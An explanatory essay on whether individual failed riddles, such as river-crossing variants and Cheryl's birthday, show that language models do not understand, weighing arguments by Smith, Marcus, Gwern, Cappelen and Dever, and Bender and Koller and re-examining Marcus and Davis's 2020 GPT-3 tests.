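# Single failed puzzles as evidence that language models do not understand

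## What the examples are and what they are meant to prove

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that continue text. Critics often cite a single mistake as evidence that a model does not understand what it reads and writes. They publish an exchange in which a chatbot gives an absurd answer to a riddle or an everyday question.

Mind Matters' *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024) is a typical case. In it, the economist Gary Smith printed an exchange with ChatGPT that came from an engineer, Abhijit Mahabal, by way of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In the puzzle, a man and a goat are on one side of a river with a boat, and both must get across. The answer is that they get in and row. In ChatGPT's answer, the man took the goat across but left the boat behind, then went back and forth, and finally ferried a cabbage that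 was not in the question. Smith tried the question on ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, printed a wrong answer from each, and concluded that such models "do not understand what words mean".

### The form of the argument

Smith's reasoning has the same shape as that of most other critics who publish such examples:

1. The model gave a wrong answer to question Q.
2. Whoever understands X would not give a wrong answer to Q.
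3. So the model does not understand X.

Critics use a wrong answer as a counterexample, a single case meant to refute the general claim that the model understands X. Many published counterexamples are also hand-picked, meaning that the critic published the answer because it was wrong and reported the other attempts only in part or not at all.

Critics usually leave step 2 unstated, but Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) stated it in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements. They gave GPT-4 a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday and tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he does not know the date and is sure that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard replies that he now knows it, and Albert then says that he does too. Albert's first remark rules out May and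 June, because the 19th occurs only in May and the 18th only in June, so in either month Bernard might have known the date. The next two remarks eliminate every remaining date except 16 July. GPT-4 solved the original wording in all three sessions. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and months, kept the structure, and opened three new sessions. GPT-4 gave two wrong answers and one right answer with faulty reasoning, and in two of the sessions it referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. They wrote that a "true understanding of the logic" would have had no difficulty with the new version. The result concerns GPT-4, now an older model, but the bulletin is more careful than most of its kind because it reports the number of sessions and how the model did on the original puzzle.

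The conclusions differ considerably in how much they say the model fails to understand. Perez-Cruz and Shin wrote of the logic underlying their puzzle. International Policy Digest's *The 'Artificial Stubbornness' of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle* concludes that the model "doesn't understand what is being asked". Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* quotes an ethicist, Merve Hickok, who says ChatGPT "does not understand context". Smith's conclusion is about the meaning of words in general. A broader conclusion needs more support from a single answer, and the main dispute is whether one answer can support any of these conclusions.

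Step 2 seems plausible because of our experience with people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explained that a short exam works on people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can predict the next mistake from one bad haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues argued that we can't assume the same of a model.

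### How a model comes to give an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and each answer it produces is a run. The same question can therefore get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next.

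A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 as the first word of its reply. The reply then begins with "no" in one run in five at temperature 1, about one in seventeen at 0.5, and one in three at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, so does the chance of "no". Early words affect the reply more than late ones because the probabilities of all later words depend on them. Once a reply to the goat question has begun by saying that the man "first" takes the goat across, it is likely to add a second crossing.

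A language model's output probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the wording of a question can affect the answer even when the meaning stays the same. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects studies in which the answer changed after reordering the information, rephrasing the question in a logically equivalent way, or adding an irrelevant remark.

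Companies place instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, where the user does not see them. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, put the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 4 at about 23,000 tokens, so a one-line riddle typed into the app came after many pages of other text. An earlier version's prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), told Claude to repeat every premise of a "classic puzzle" word for word before answering, in case the puzzle was a new variant. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* counts this among the lines that Anthropic wrote to foil well-known trick questions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises these instructions from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API, through which programmers send text to the model. A critic who uses the app and a researcher who uses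 the API can therefore get different answers from the same model.

In "reasoning" mode, some models write a long intermediate text before the reply, as their developers trained them to do. The reply then depends partly on this text, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that it improves performance on logical tasks. How much of it a model writes may depend on a button, the user's subscription or the software, and a screenshot of a question and answer need not show any of this. 9to5Mac reports that GPT-5 automatically routed some requests to a quick answer and others to longer deliberation. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for paying users and a "Think" button for free ones.

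ChatGPT is the name of an app, and OpenAI keeps replacing the model inside it, so the name does not identify a model either. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out before the end of that year, and by September 2026 the line had reached GPT-6 Astra. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 from the app, and in the same week it changed the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers without renaming the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, along with presets that give some subscribers a different model from others. Hofstadter added to the goat exchange that he did not know which version of ChatGPT had produced it, so nobody can now repeat the question under the same conditions.

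### Three recurring types of question

A nonsense question assumes something absurd, and the model fails if it answers in earnest. Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 are the best known. One from International Policy Digest comes close: a minister in New York has to get some donuts, a civil servant and a farmer across to Amsterdam. He has no boat, only roller skates that carry one passenger or item at a time, and he may use Air Force One. ChatGPT worked out a timetable of shuttle trips in which the civil servant travels to Amsterdam twice. (The question does have a sensible answer, which is to put everybody on the plane.)

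Some examples change a detail in a familiar riddle so that the usual solution no longer fits, though the riddle still resembles one that occurs many times in the training text. The goat question is one example. Another, in The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, has a farmer with two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals. Some models of the time proposed five crossings where one is enough. ChatGPT began the standard ferrying routine when International Policy Digest told it of a toothless wolf, a dead goat and a plastic cabbage, and again when told of a boat a hundred feet long. In the 2023 TED talk *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi asked how to measure six litres with a twelve-litre jug and a six-litre jug, and GPT-4 poured water back and forth instead of filling the smaller one.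 All these changes make the riddle trivial. Changing the months in Cheryl's birthday is different, because the puzzle stays as hard as before and the old method still solves it.

Some of the examples are everyday questions whose answers depend on a condition the asker takes for granted. One example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, since the car has to get there too. In Choi's example, five pieces of clothing took five hours to dry in the sun, and the question is how long thirty would take. GPT-4 answered thirty hours. Choi assumed that all thirty would hang out together and dry in the same five hours. But thirty hours is correct if there is room for only five at a time, because the clothes would have to dry in six batches. The question doesn't state how much room there is, which makes it a test of common sense but also leaves its marking open to argument. *Whack-A-Mole*,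 Davis's poem about Choi's question, relates that the model got it right two months later and then failed a reworded version. Davis treats the model's understanding as a matter of degree, calling it "very thin".

Some well-known failures fit none of these types. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) opens with a model answering that 2.11 is greater than 2.9, and miscounted letters are another popular example. In nearly all the examples, a reader needs no expertise to see the mistake. Song and colleagues note that research on reasoning failures typically begins with "simple, intuitive tests" of this sort and goes on to larger systematic ones, but people who publish a single puzzle often stop at the first step.

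### What "understand" can mean

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether language models understand language "and if so in what sense", and much of the disagreement is about the second part. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51 per cent agreed, and 49 per cent disagreed, that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided". "Understand" is used in at least four senses, and a wrong answer is stronger evidence against understanding in some of them than in others.

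"Understanding" can mean the conscious experience of seeing the point. A wrong answer has no bearing on whether a system has that experience, because conscious people often get riddles wrong, and pocket calculators get sums right though no one thinks they have experiences.

Understanding can also mean a link between words and the world. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that people connect with a sensation and a model connects only with other words. The philosopher John Searle made the classic argument in 1980 with his Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. Stevan Harnad later compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument does not depend on whether a model makes mistakes.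 Mistakes matter more in the octopus test that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed in 2020. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. It is exposed when an emergency comes up for which it has no pattern. On their view, a system without links to the world should be expected to fail in this way. But a system with good links could make the same mistakes for other reasons, so failures are only weak evidence that the links are missing. Many current models also take in images and sound, which complicates any argument about training on text alone.

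A wrong answer has more to do with understanding in the sense of having an internal model of the situation, such as a record of where the man, the goat and the boat are. Smith's conclusion about "what words mean" concerns the link to the world, but his evidence, that the chatbots lost track of who was on which bank, concerns the internal model. Researchers can also look for internal models directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which a team found an internal pattern that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and at pictures of it. When the team forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge, which suggests that the pattern helps produce Claude's answers. Beckmann and Queloz think that the same language model contains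 both such structures and shallow rules of thumb, and that different tasks engage different ones. If so, a self-contradictory answer about a goat is decent evidence that the chatbot wasn't using an accurate internal model of the river crossing in that run, but much weaker evidence about other runs and other questions.

Wrong answers bear most directly on understanding in the sense of using a concept reliably, which takes more than being able to define it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94 per cent of the time, but even then they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding in terms of reliability. They specify a set of questions and how often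 each comes up, and score each answer between 0 and 1. A person or a machine understands the subject if the average score is high, say above 0.7, and ridiculous answers, those that score 0, are very rare, say fewer than one in a thousand. They chose not to set the limit at zero, partly because people whom everyone credits with understanding have occasional lapses. In 2024 they judged that the models of the day failed the test on any demanding subject because they gave ridiculous answers too often. By this definition, ChatGPT's reply about the goat and the cabbage is one ridiculous answer, and the verdict depends on how many more the same version would give over the whole set of questions.

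## What one wrong answer can and cannot show

A farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river. If he leaves them unattended, the fox will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the grain. In the classic puzzle, his boat holds him and only one of the three, so he needs seven crossings. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever told the ChatGPT of the time that the boat was large enough for the farmer and all his belongings. ChatGPT gave the classic solution anyway. How much this answer proves depends on which claim a critic uses it against.

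### One answer and four claims

A single mistake refutes the claim that ChatGPT never makes mistakes on river-crossing puzzles, but hardly anyone claims this, and people would still have to agree that the answer is a mistake. Cappelen and Dever point out that the ferrying plan isn't wrong, since everything reaches the other bank uneaten. It is an error only if the question explicitly or implicitly asks for the fewest crossings.

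The claim that ChatGPT usually gets the question right allows for some failures. If it has answered correctly in 90 runs out of 100, one more wrong answer lowers the share from 90 per cent to 89.1. A single answer matters more when there are no other runs, because a wrong one is nine times as likely from a model that fails in 90 per cent of runs as from one that fails in 10 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the answer was chosen at random, whereas critics publish answers they picked for being wrong.

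A third claim is that ChatGPT has the ability to solve the altered puzzle. People often fail to use abilities they have, as when a good pianist plays a wrong note. Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the large-boat puzzle again and asked it to read carefully and not assume the puzzle was a familiar one. This time ChatGPT had the farmer put everything in the boat, so the first answer did not show that it was unable to find the short solution. But the hint made the puzzle much easier, because most of the difficulty is in noticing that the puzzle has changed. The first answer is still some evidence that ChatGPT was poor at noticing such changes without help. Cappelen and Dever do not say how many times they ran either wording, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

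One wrong answer cannot establish the broadest conclusion, that ChatGPT understands nothing. The usual argument from a wrong answer is logically valid, but it assumes that anyone who understands X would get the question right, which becomes less plausible as X becomes broader. The assumption is at least arguable if X is "river-crossing puzzles". If X is "anything at all", it is false, because a small child can know what a fox is without being able to solve the fox puzzle.

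### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists use "competence" for what a system can do and "performance" for what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim". People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammatical rules. But English speakers who fail to understand Mandarin lack the knowledge itself.

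Researchers who study infants and animals often have to tell whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they expected unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Testing an ability in a way that avoids such an obstacle can also provide evidence that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees may fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much more likely that the failure reflects a lack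 of competence.

Firestone wanted researchers to treat machines in the same way, and his examples come from the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. One system labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes a "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it could not have answered "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. The machine's answer therefore seemed absurd partly because of the form of the test. Firestone also describes a failure that he could not explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. On one version of the task, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million. There were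 only two possible answers, and blurred vision could not explain the result. Firestone took this record of failure, which was far more than one wrong answer, as good evidence that those networks lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that does not mention knowledge. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, for example by having memorised the answer, but seldom consider that it might fail despite competence. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking this second possibility "auxiliary oversight" and describe three ways it can arise.

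A model can fail a test because the test demands something besides the ability in question. Hu and Frank asked models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often favoured the correct sentence more reliably than the models' explicit answers did, so some models were sensitive to the grammar but bad at answering questions about it.

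A model may also answer wrongly because it did too little computation first. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step any number of times. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

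In the third case, a second process interferes with the one that would produce the right answer. Researchers found this in networks they had trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Even after a network had developed a general method, sums it had memorised earlier continued to interfere with its answers to new ones. ChatGPT's answer about the large boat looks like interference from a memorised solution, but the answer alone cannot confirm this.

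It can be difficult to decide which of a puzzle's demands are separate from the ability it tests. Webb and colleagues reported that models did as well as people at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated such puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. If counting is a separate skill, the failures are weak evidence about analogical reasoning. But someone could equally say that analogical reasoning consists of applying a relation in an unfamiliar setting. Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle such disputes by finding out whether the failure comes from the same parts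 of the model that produce its successes. This can't be done from a screenshot of the answer because it requires looking inside the model.

Critics may excuse mistakes in people that they count against models. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) offers two consistent policies for tests of grammar. Researchers can discount some errors by both people and models as lapses of performance, or they can count the errors of both, under matching conditions.

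### Gwern's asymmetry

In 2020, people were publishing the failures of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. The essayist Gwern wrote that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and that what matters is whether any prompt works. He compared a failed prompt to an intelligence test given to a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly get a top score by accident.

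Arram Sabeti made the same point in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* by having GPT-3 write stories with the same title and author but different opening lines. GPT-3 made more spelling and grammar mistakes when the opening line presented the story as coming from a fan-fiction website than when it promised an "award winning" story. Sabeti printed only five stories for each opening and judged them himself. Still, it makes sense that a program which continues text would write badly after an opening that suggests bad writing, and such misspellings don't show that it can't spell.

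A single correct answer proves ability only if the model was unlikely to reach it some other way, so successes and failures differ less as evidence than they seem to. Suppose a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question and someone tries ten different prompts. The chance that at least one prompt gets the right answer is 1,023 in 1,024. The person who picks out the successful prompt already knows the answer, so the result depends partly on that person's knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a single result, whether a success or a failure, does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

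Critics can also object that Gwern's rule makes it impossible to test any claim that a model lacks an ability. However many prompts fail, a defender can say that an untried one would work. This is a fair objection to the rule as he worded it, but his own practice was less extreme. He listed four things to rule out before concluding that a model can't do something: too little room for text, a bad prompt, the way the software splits words into tokens, and unlucky sampling. He also reported a negative result from giving GPT-3 examples of a parity task, in which the right answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd. The probabilities of the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, and he concluded that the model was learning nothing from them.

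Gwern's parity result suggests a way round the objection. No experiment can show that no prompt will ever work, but one can show that GPT-3 does not learn parity from examples in its prompt, because this claim specifies the model, the task and the method. Critics who write that a model "can't" do something often specify none of the three. Some critics are also asking a different question, whether people can rely on the model. Showing that some unusual wording would have worked does not answer them, because ordinary users won't know which wording to choose.

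### The argument from robustness

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has a better argument than the one from a single failed prompt. In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), he replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found that newer models correctly answered several of Marcus's old examples. One example in his reply came from his collaborator Ernest Davis, who had asked GPT-3, "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had recently improved GPT-3's results on some tests. GPT-3 replied that the cow had to be buried and a new one born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

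Marcus used GPT-3's wrong answer to argue that larger models give more right answers because they have seen more word sequences, that this is not comprehension, and that they therefore remain easy to break. The argument assumes that understanding is robust, so someone who understands death will not get it wrong just because a question is odd. If a model makes a mistake that no competent person would make, its correct answers about death probably came from something other than understanding, such as resemblance to sentences in the training text.

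The argument works well when the wrong answer suggests how the model got the right ones. When Perez-Cruz and Shin tested GPT-4, it solved the original Cheryl's birthday puzzle, then referred to May and June in a version that no longer contained those months. The best explanation is that it was drawing on the familiar version, which casts doubt on its earlier success with the original puzzle. The error casts less doubt on its answers to questions that resemble nothing in the training text.

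The cow example contains no such trace. The question presupposes that the cow will live again, so GPT-3 may have continued the text on that assumption, whatever information it had about death. Asking it whether dead cows ever come back to life would help test this. If GPT-3 reliably answered no, the fault would lie in how it handled a misleading question. If its answers varied with the wording, Marcus's explanation would be more likely.

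How much an absurd answer should count against understanding depends on how often a system that does understand would give it. To use invented numbers, if one in a thousand people who understand death would say "nine months" in a moment of inattention, and half of those who don't understand it would say so, the answer is 500 times as likely from someone who doesn't understand. But if a model that had the concept would still give that answer in one run in ten, because of sampling or a misleading prompt, and a model without it would do so in half its runs, the answer is only five times as likely from the model without the concept. An absurd answer is strong evidence against a person's understanding because we know from experience that competent people almost never give one. A critic would need evidence to assume the same of a model.

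According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that we can't generalise from a machine's performance to its competence as we do with people. We can reasonably expect a person who does one sophisticated thing to be capable of many others, but we can't expect this of a machine. Critics usually cite this difference against people who are impressed by a model's successes, but it also limits what the critics can conclude from its failures. If a model's success on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next, a failure is weak evidence too.

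The robustness argument becomes circular when critics infer from a model's failures that it has no understanding and then dismiss its successes for that reason. No result could then count in the model's favour. The strictest reading of Gwern's rule has the opposite problem, because it lets no result count against the model. Marcus avoids circularity, at least in principle. He concedes that no single example is certain to hold up when a system's answers vary from run to run, and says that the general kind of failure has to recur. He also says that he could retire if models ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. His argument therefore rests on a pattern of failures, which the cow example only illustrates, and it makes a prediction about later models.

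### Cappelen and Dever's reply

Cappelen and Dever use the name "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for inferring that a system has no mind because it performs poorly. Their main reply is that people fail in the same ways. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and walk away mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs or don't understand language. If such failures don't disprove a child's understanding, they can't by themselves disprove a model's.

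Cappelen and Dever accept that how often a model fails can matter, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic standard. They cite a test by Valmeekam and colleagues in which an early model produced workable plans for rearranging toy blocks 1 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for people. But a success rate depends on the tasks chosen. An eight-year-old will plan how to eat a chocolate bar almost perfectly and fail at a hard enough puzzle, and a model will do better than the child on some sets of tasks and worse on others. Critics who rely on failure rates therefore have to explain why their set of tasks is the one that matters.

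Some wrong answers seem worse than others. A person who names St. Louis as the capital of Missouri has made an ordinary mistake, while a person who answers "grilled cheese sandwiches" doesn't seem to have understood the question at all. Cappelen and Dever reply that such an answer is weaker evidence against understanding once there is an explanation for it, such as the person having misheard. They explain the large-boat answer by comparing ChatGPT to a student who reads too fast and answers the question he was expecting.

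A critic might say instead that the models fail at things that are too easy. Someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 has made only one small mistake, but the sum is so basic that we may doubt they can add. Cappelen and Dever reply that a case that is easy for people need not be easy for a model. People who look at the hollow side of a mask reliably see an ordinary face, because nearly all the faces we meet bulge outwards, yet nobody concludes from this error that people can't see. The hollow mask is an abnormal case for human vision, which evolution shaped. Different cases may be abnormal for models, because training shaped them instead.

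If critics accepted every excuse of this kind, no failure could ever count as evidence that a model doesn't understand. Cappelen and Dever deny that they would excuse every failure, and they agree that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, only simulated conversation. They suggest choosing whichever interpretation of a failure explains and predicts more. When a safecracker fails to open a safe, for example, his accomplices should use this test to decide whether he can open safes in general but sometimes fails, or can open only certain kinds of lock.

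ChatGPT may have failed the fox puzzle because it could solve river-crossing puzzles but was careless, or because it could only reproduce the classic solution. The effect of the hint favours carelessness, because a program that could only reproduce the classic solution would have done so again. But Cappelen and Dever also tried a version in which the grain eats the fox if they are left alone. This version has no solution, because whichever one the farmer takes first, one of the other two eats the other. ChatGPT gave the classic solution, and each time they pointed out the problem, it proposed another plan that did not work. A careless student would have seen the difficulty after a correction or two. These results fit an intermediate explanation better than either hypothesis, namely that the ChatGPT of the time could use a simple change in the puzzle once someone had pointed it out, but could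 not work out that a puzzle had no solution.

The reply shows that failures of this kind are compatible with understanding, but not that the models understand. Cappelen and Dever believe that they do, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They base this on everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. Someone who rejects that thesis can still agree with them that a silly answer about a boat doesn't refute it.

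### An argument that does not need failures

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is often cited alongside examples of absurd answers, but it depends on what models are trained on, not on the mistakes they make. They distinguish form, the words and sentences themselves, from meaning, which relates those words to something outside language. A model trained only to predict text has only form to learn from. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text, because its training data doesn't include the things outside language that the words relate to.

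Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, considers Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some common definitions of "meaning" but not all. He also points out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks that consist entirely of language. A translation program might use a detailed internal model of the world to interpret every sentence. If it had built that model from text alone, it would still be working without meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Their octopus fails when an emergency comes up, but the story illustrates the argument and is not one of its premises.

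So the argument would be just as strong if ChatGPT had solved every version of the fox puzzle. A critic has to dispute its definition of meaning or deny that the model learned from form alone. Bowman notes that the argument doesn't justify strong predictions about models that also learn from images. Cappelen and Dever discuss it with the objections that models lack something necessary for having a mind, separately from the arguments from failure.

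Bowman found that other researchers often blur this distinction. One paper cited Bender and Koller for the claim that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data rather than by understanding language better. That claim is about how particular models behave, so only tests of those models can support it.

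## How the best-known examples were found

Two of the best-known collections of wrong answers come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and has since replaced. In August 2020 two critics, Marcus and Davis, published six of its mistakes in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review. They put the full list of their tests online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Two years later Hofstadter published nine absurd answers in The Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, with almost no information about how he had obtained them. Neither collection is evidence about current models, but the first is still worth reading closely because Marcus and Davis recorded enough for anyone to compare their conclusions with their results.

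### The 157 tests of August 2020

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the beginnings of stories and judged its continuations. In one story, somebody absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the host of a dinner party wants to eat in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had the host use a table saw to "cut the door in half and remove the top half". That would not widen the doorway, and a table saw, which is a bench with a blade in it, cannot cut a door that is still standing. In a third, GPT-3 sent a lawyer whose suit was stained to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense of what those words mean".

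OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. They marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly correct or barely possible. The 157 tests produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. All six examples in the article were failures. The article linked to the list but did not mention that GPT-3 had succeeded about as often as it had failed.

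These totals don't give a failure rate either, and Marcus and Davis call them "essentially meaningless". They designed the questions to be difficult for the language technology of the time. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every question that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of the dropped questions, so nobody can work out how many there were. One blogger who went through the list said there could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure.

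The blogger also noticed that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, all 157 results would have been failures. Instead, 45 per cent were successes, so a bad answer in the game was a poor guide to how GPT-3 would answer the same question. The game may have used a different version or settings, or placed other text before the question, and some of the bad answers may have been due to chance. Marcus and Davis firmly discouraged other researchers from using the list to measure progress, although they reran the tests in 2022.

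### One prompt at two settings

Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable next token, and once with the settings he preferred for his own work. Those settings were a temperature of 0.7, sampling from only the most probable tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, and a penalty that made tokens less likely the more often they had already occurred.

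The sawn door came from the run at temperature 0. At Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3 wrote that to get the table into the living room "you will have to take it apart", and Marcus and Davis marked this a success. In a story about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette, the temperature 0 run had the cigarette butt get stuck in the glass, which they accepted, while at the other settings GPT-3 turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The list therefore contains an acceptable answer to the same prompt for two of the six examples, but MIT Technology Review printed the sawn door and the cremation association without the better answers or the settings.

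By a count of the list, Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts at both temperature settings, and 35 of them received different verdicts. In 22 of the 35, one answer was a success and the other a failure. GPT-3 did better at temperature 0, succeeding in 48 of 82 tests, compared with 23 of 75 at the other setting. With only one run of each prompt per setting, it is impossible to tell how much of this difference was due to chance.

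The list also contains better evidence for Marcus and Davis's view than the article does. Twenty-one prompts failed at both settings, including the one about the lawyer's bathing suit and all four questions about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse (though many people might get those wrong too). The grape juice prompt also failed at both settings. Marcus and Davis ran the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice, but the article left these versions out. At temperature 0, the drinker went to hospital in all three and died in the grape juice version. At the other settings, the drinker took two gulps of cranberry juice with bleach and found that "It tastes OK".

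Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 "seems to assume that grape juice is a poison". But the story ended in disaster with all four liquids at temperature 0. GPT-3 was probably completing a familiar kind of story, in which someone who drinks a suspicious mixture comes to harm, and this is a likelier explanation than a false belief about grape juice. Marcus and Davis say much the same elsewhere in the article, where they explain that words like "You are now dead" often follow sentences of this kind. The four drinks together support that explanation far better than the grape juice alone, because they show that the ending hardly depended on which liquid was in the drink, even though the liquid should have decided it.

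MIT Technology Review did report one prompt that produced the right answer. The prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered both as options, and GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture". Marcus and Davis replied that users cannot know beforehand which wording will work. GPT-3 may also have guessed between the two options, and Marcus and Davis gave no result for bleach in the same format. This prompt does not appear among the 157 tests either.

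### Disputes about the marking

Marcus and Davis marked the answers themselves, and the blogger thought many of their verdicts were unfair. In one test, a restaurant forgets to bring a customer a spoon, so the customer tries to drink cold soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this a failure because no one does that in a restaurant, although the eyeglasses in the prompt were already unrealistic. In one version of the grape juice story, the drinker stops after seeing the look on a brother's face. They marked this a failure because the brother had no reason to be concerned, although the next sentence of the story could easily have given one.

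These objections have some force, because a story can continue in many reasonable ways, which makes it harder to call a continuation wrong than an answer. The marking is also inconsistent in places. A continuation that switched from a cat at a mouse hole to a pig being hit by a car was marked a failure because the pig had nothing to do with the cat. One that switched from Andrea and Hector on a beach to somebody called Carla was marked a success with a "mild non-sequitur". Other failures are hard to dispute. One prompt described a shelf of 15 trophies, of which the owner sells five and replaces one, and GPT-3 put the new total at 15.

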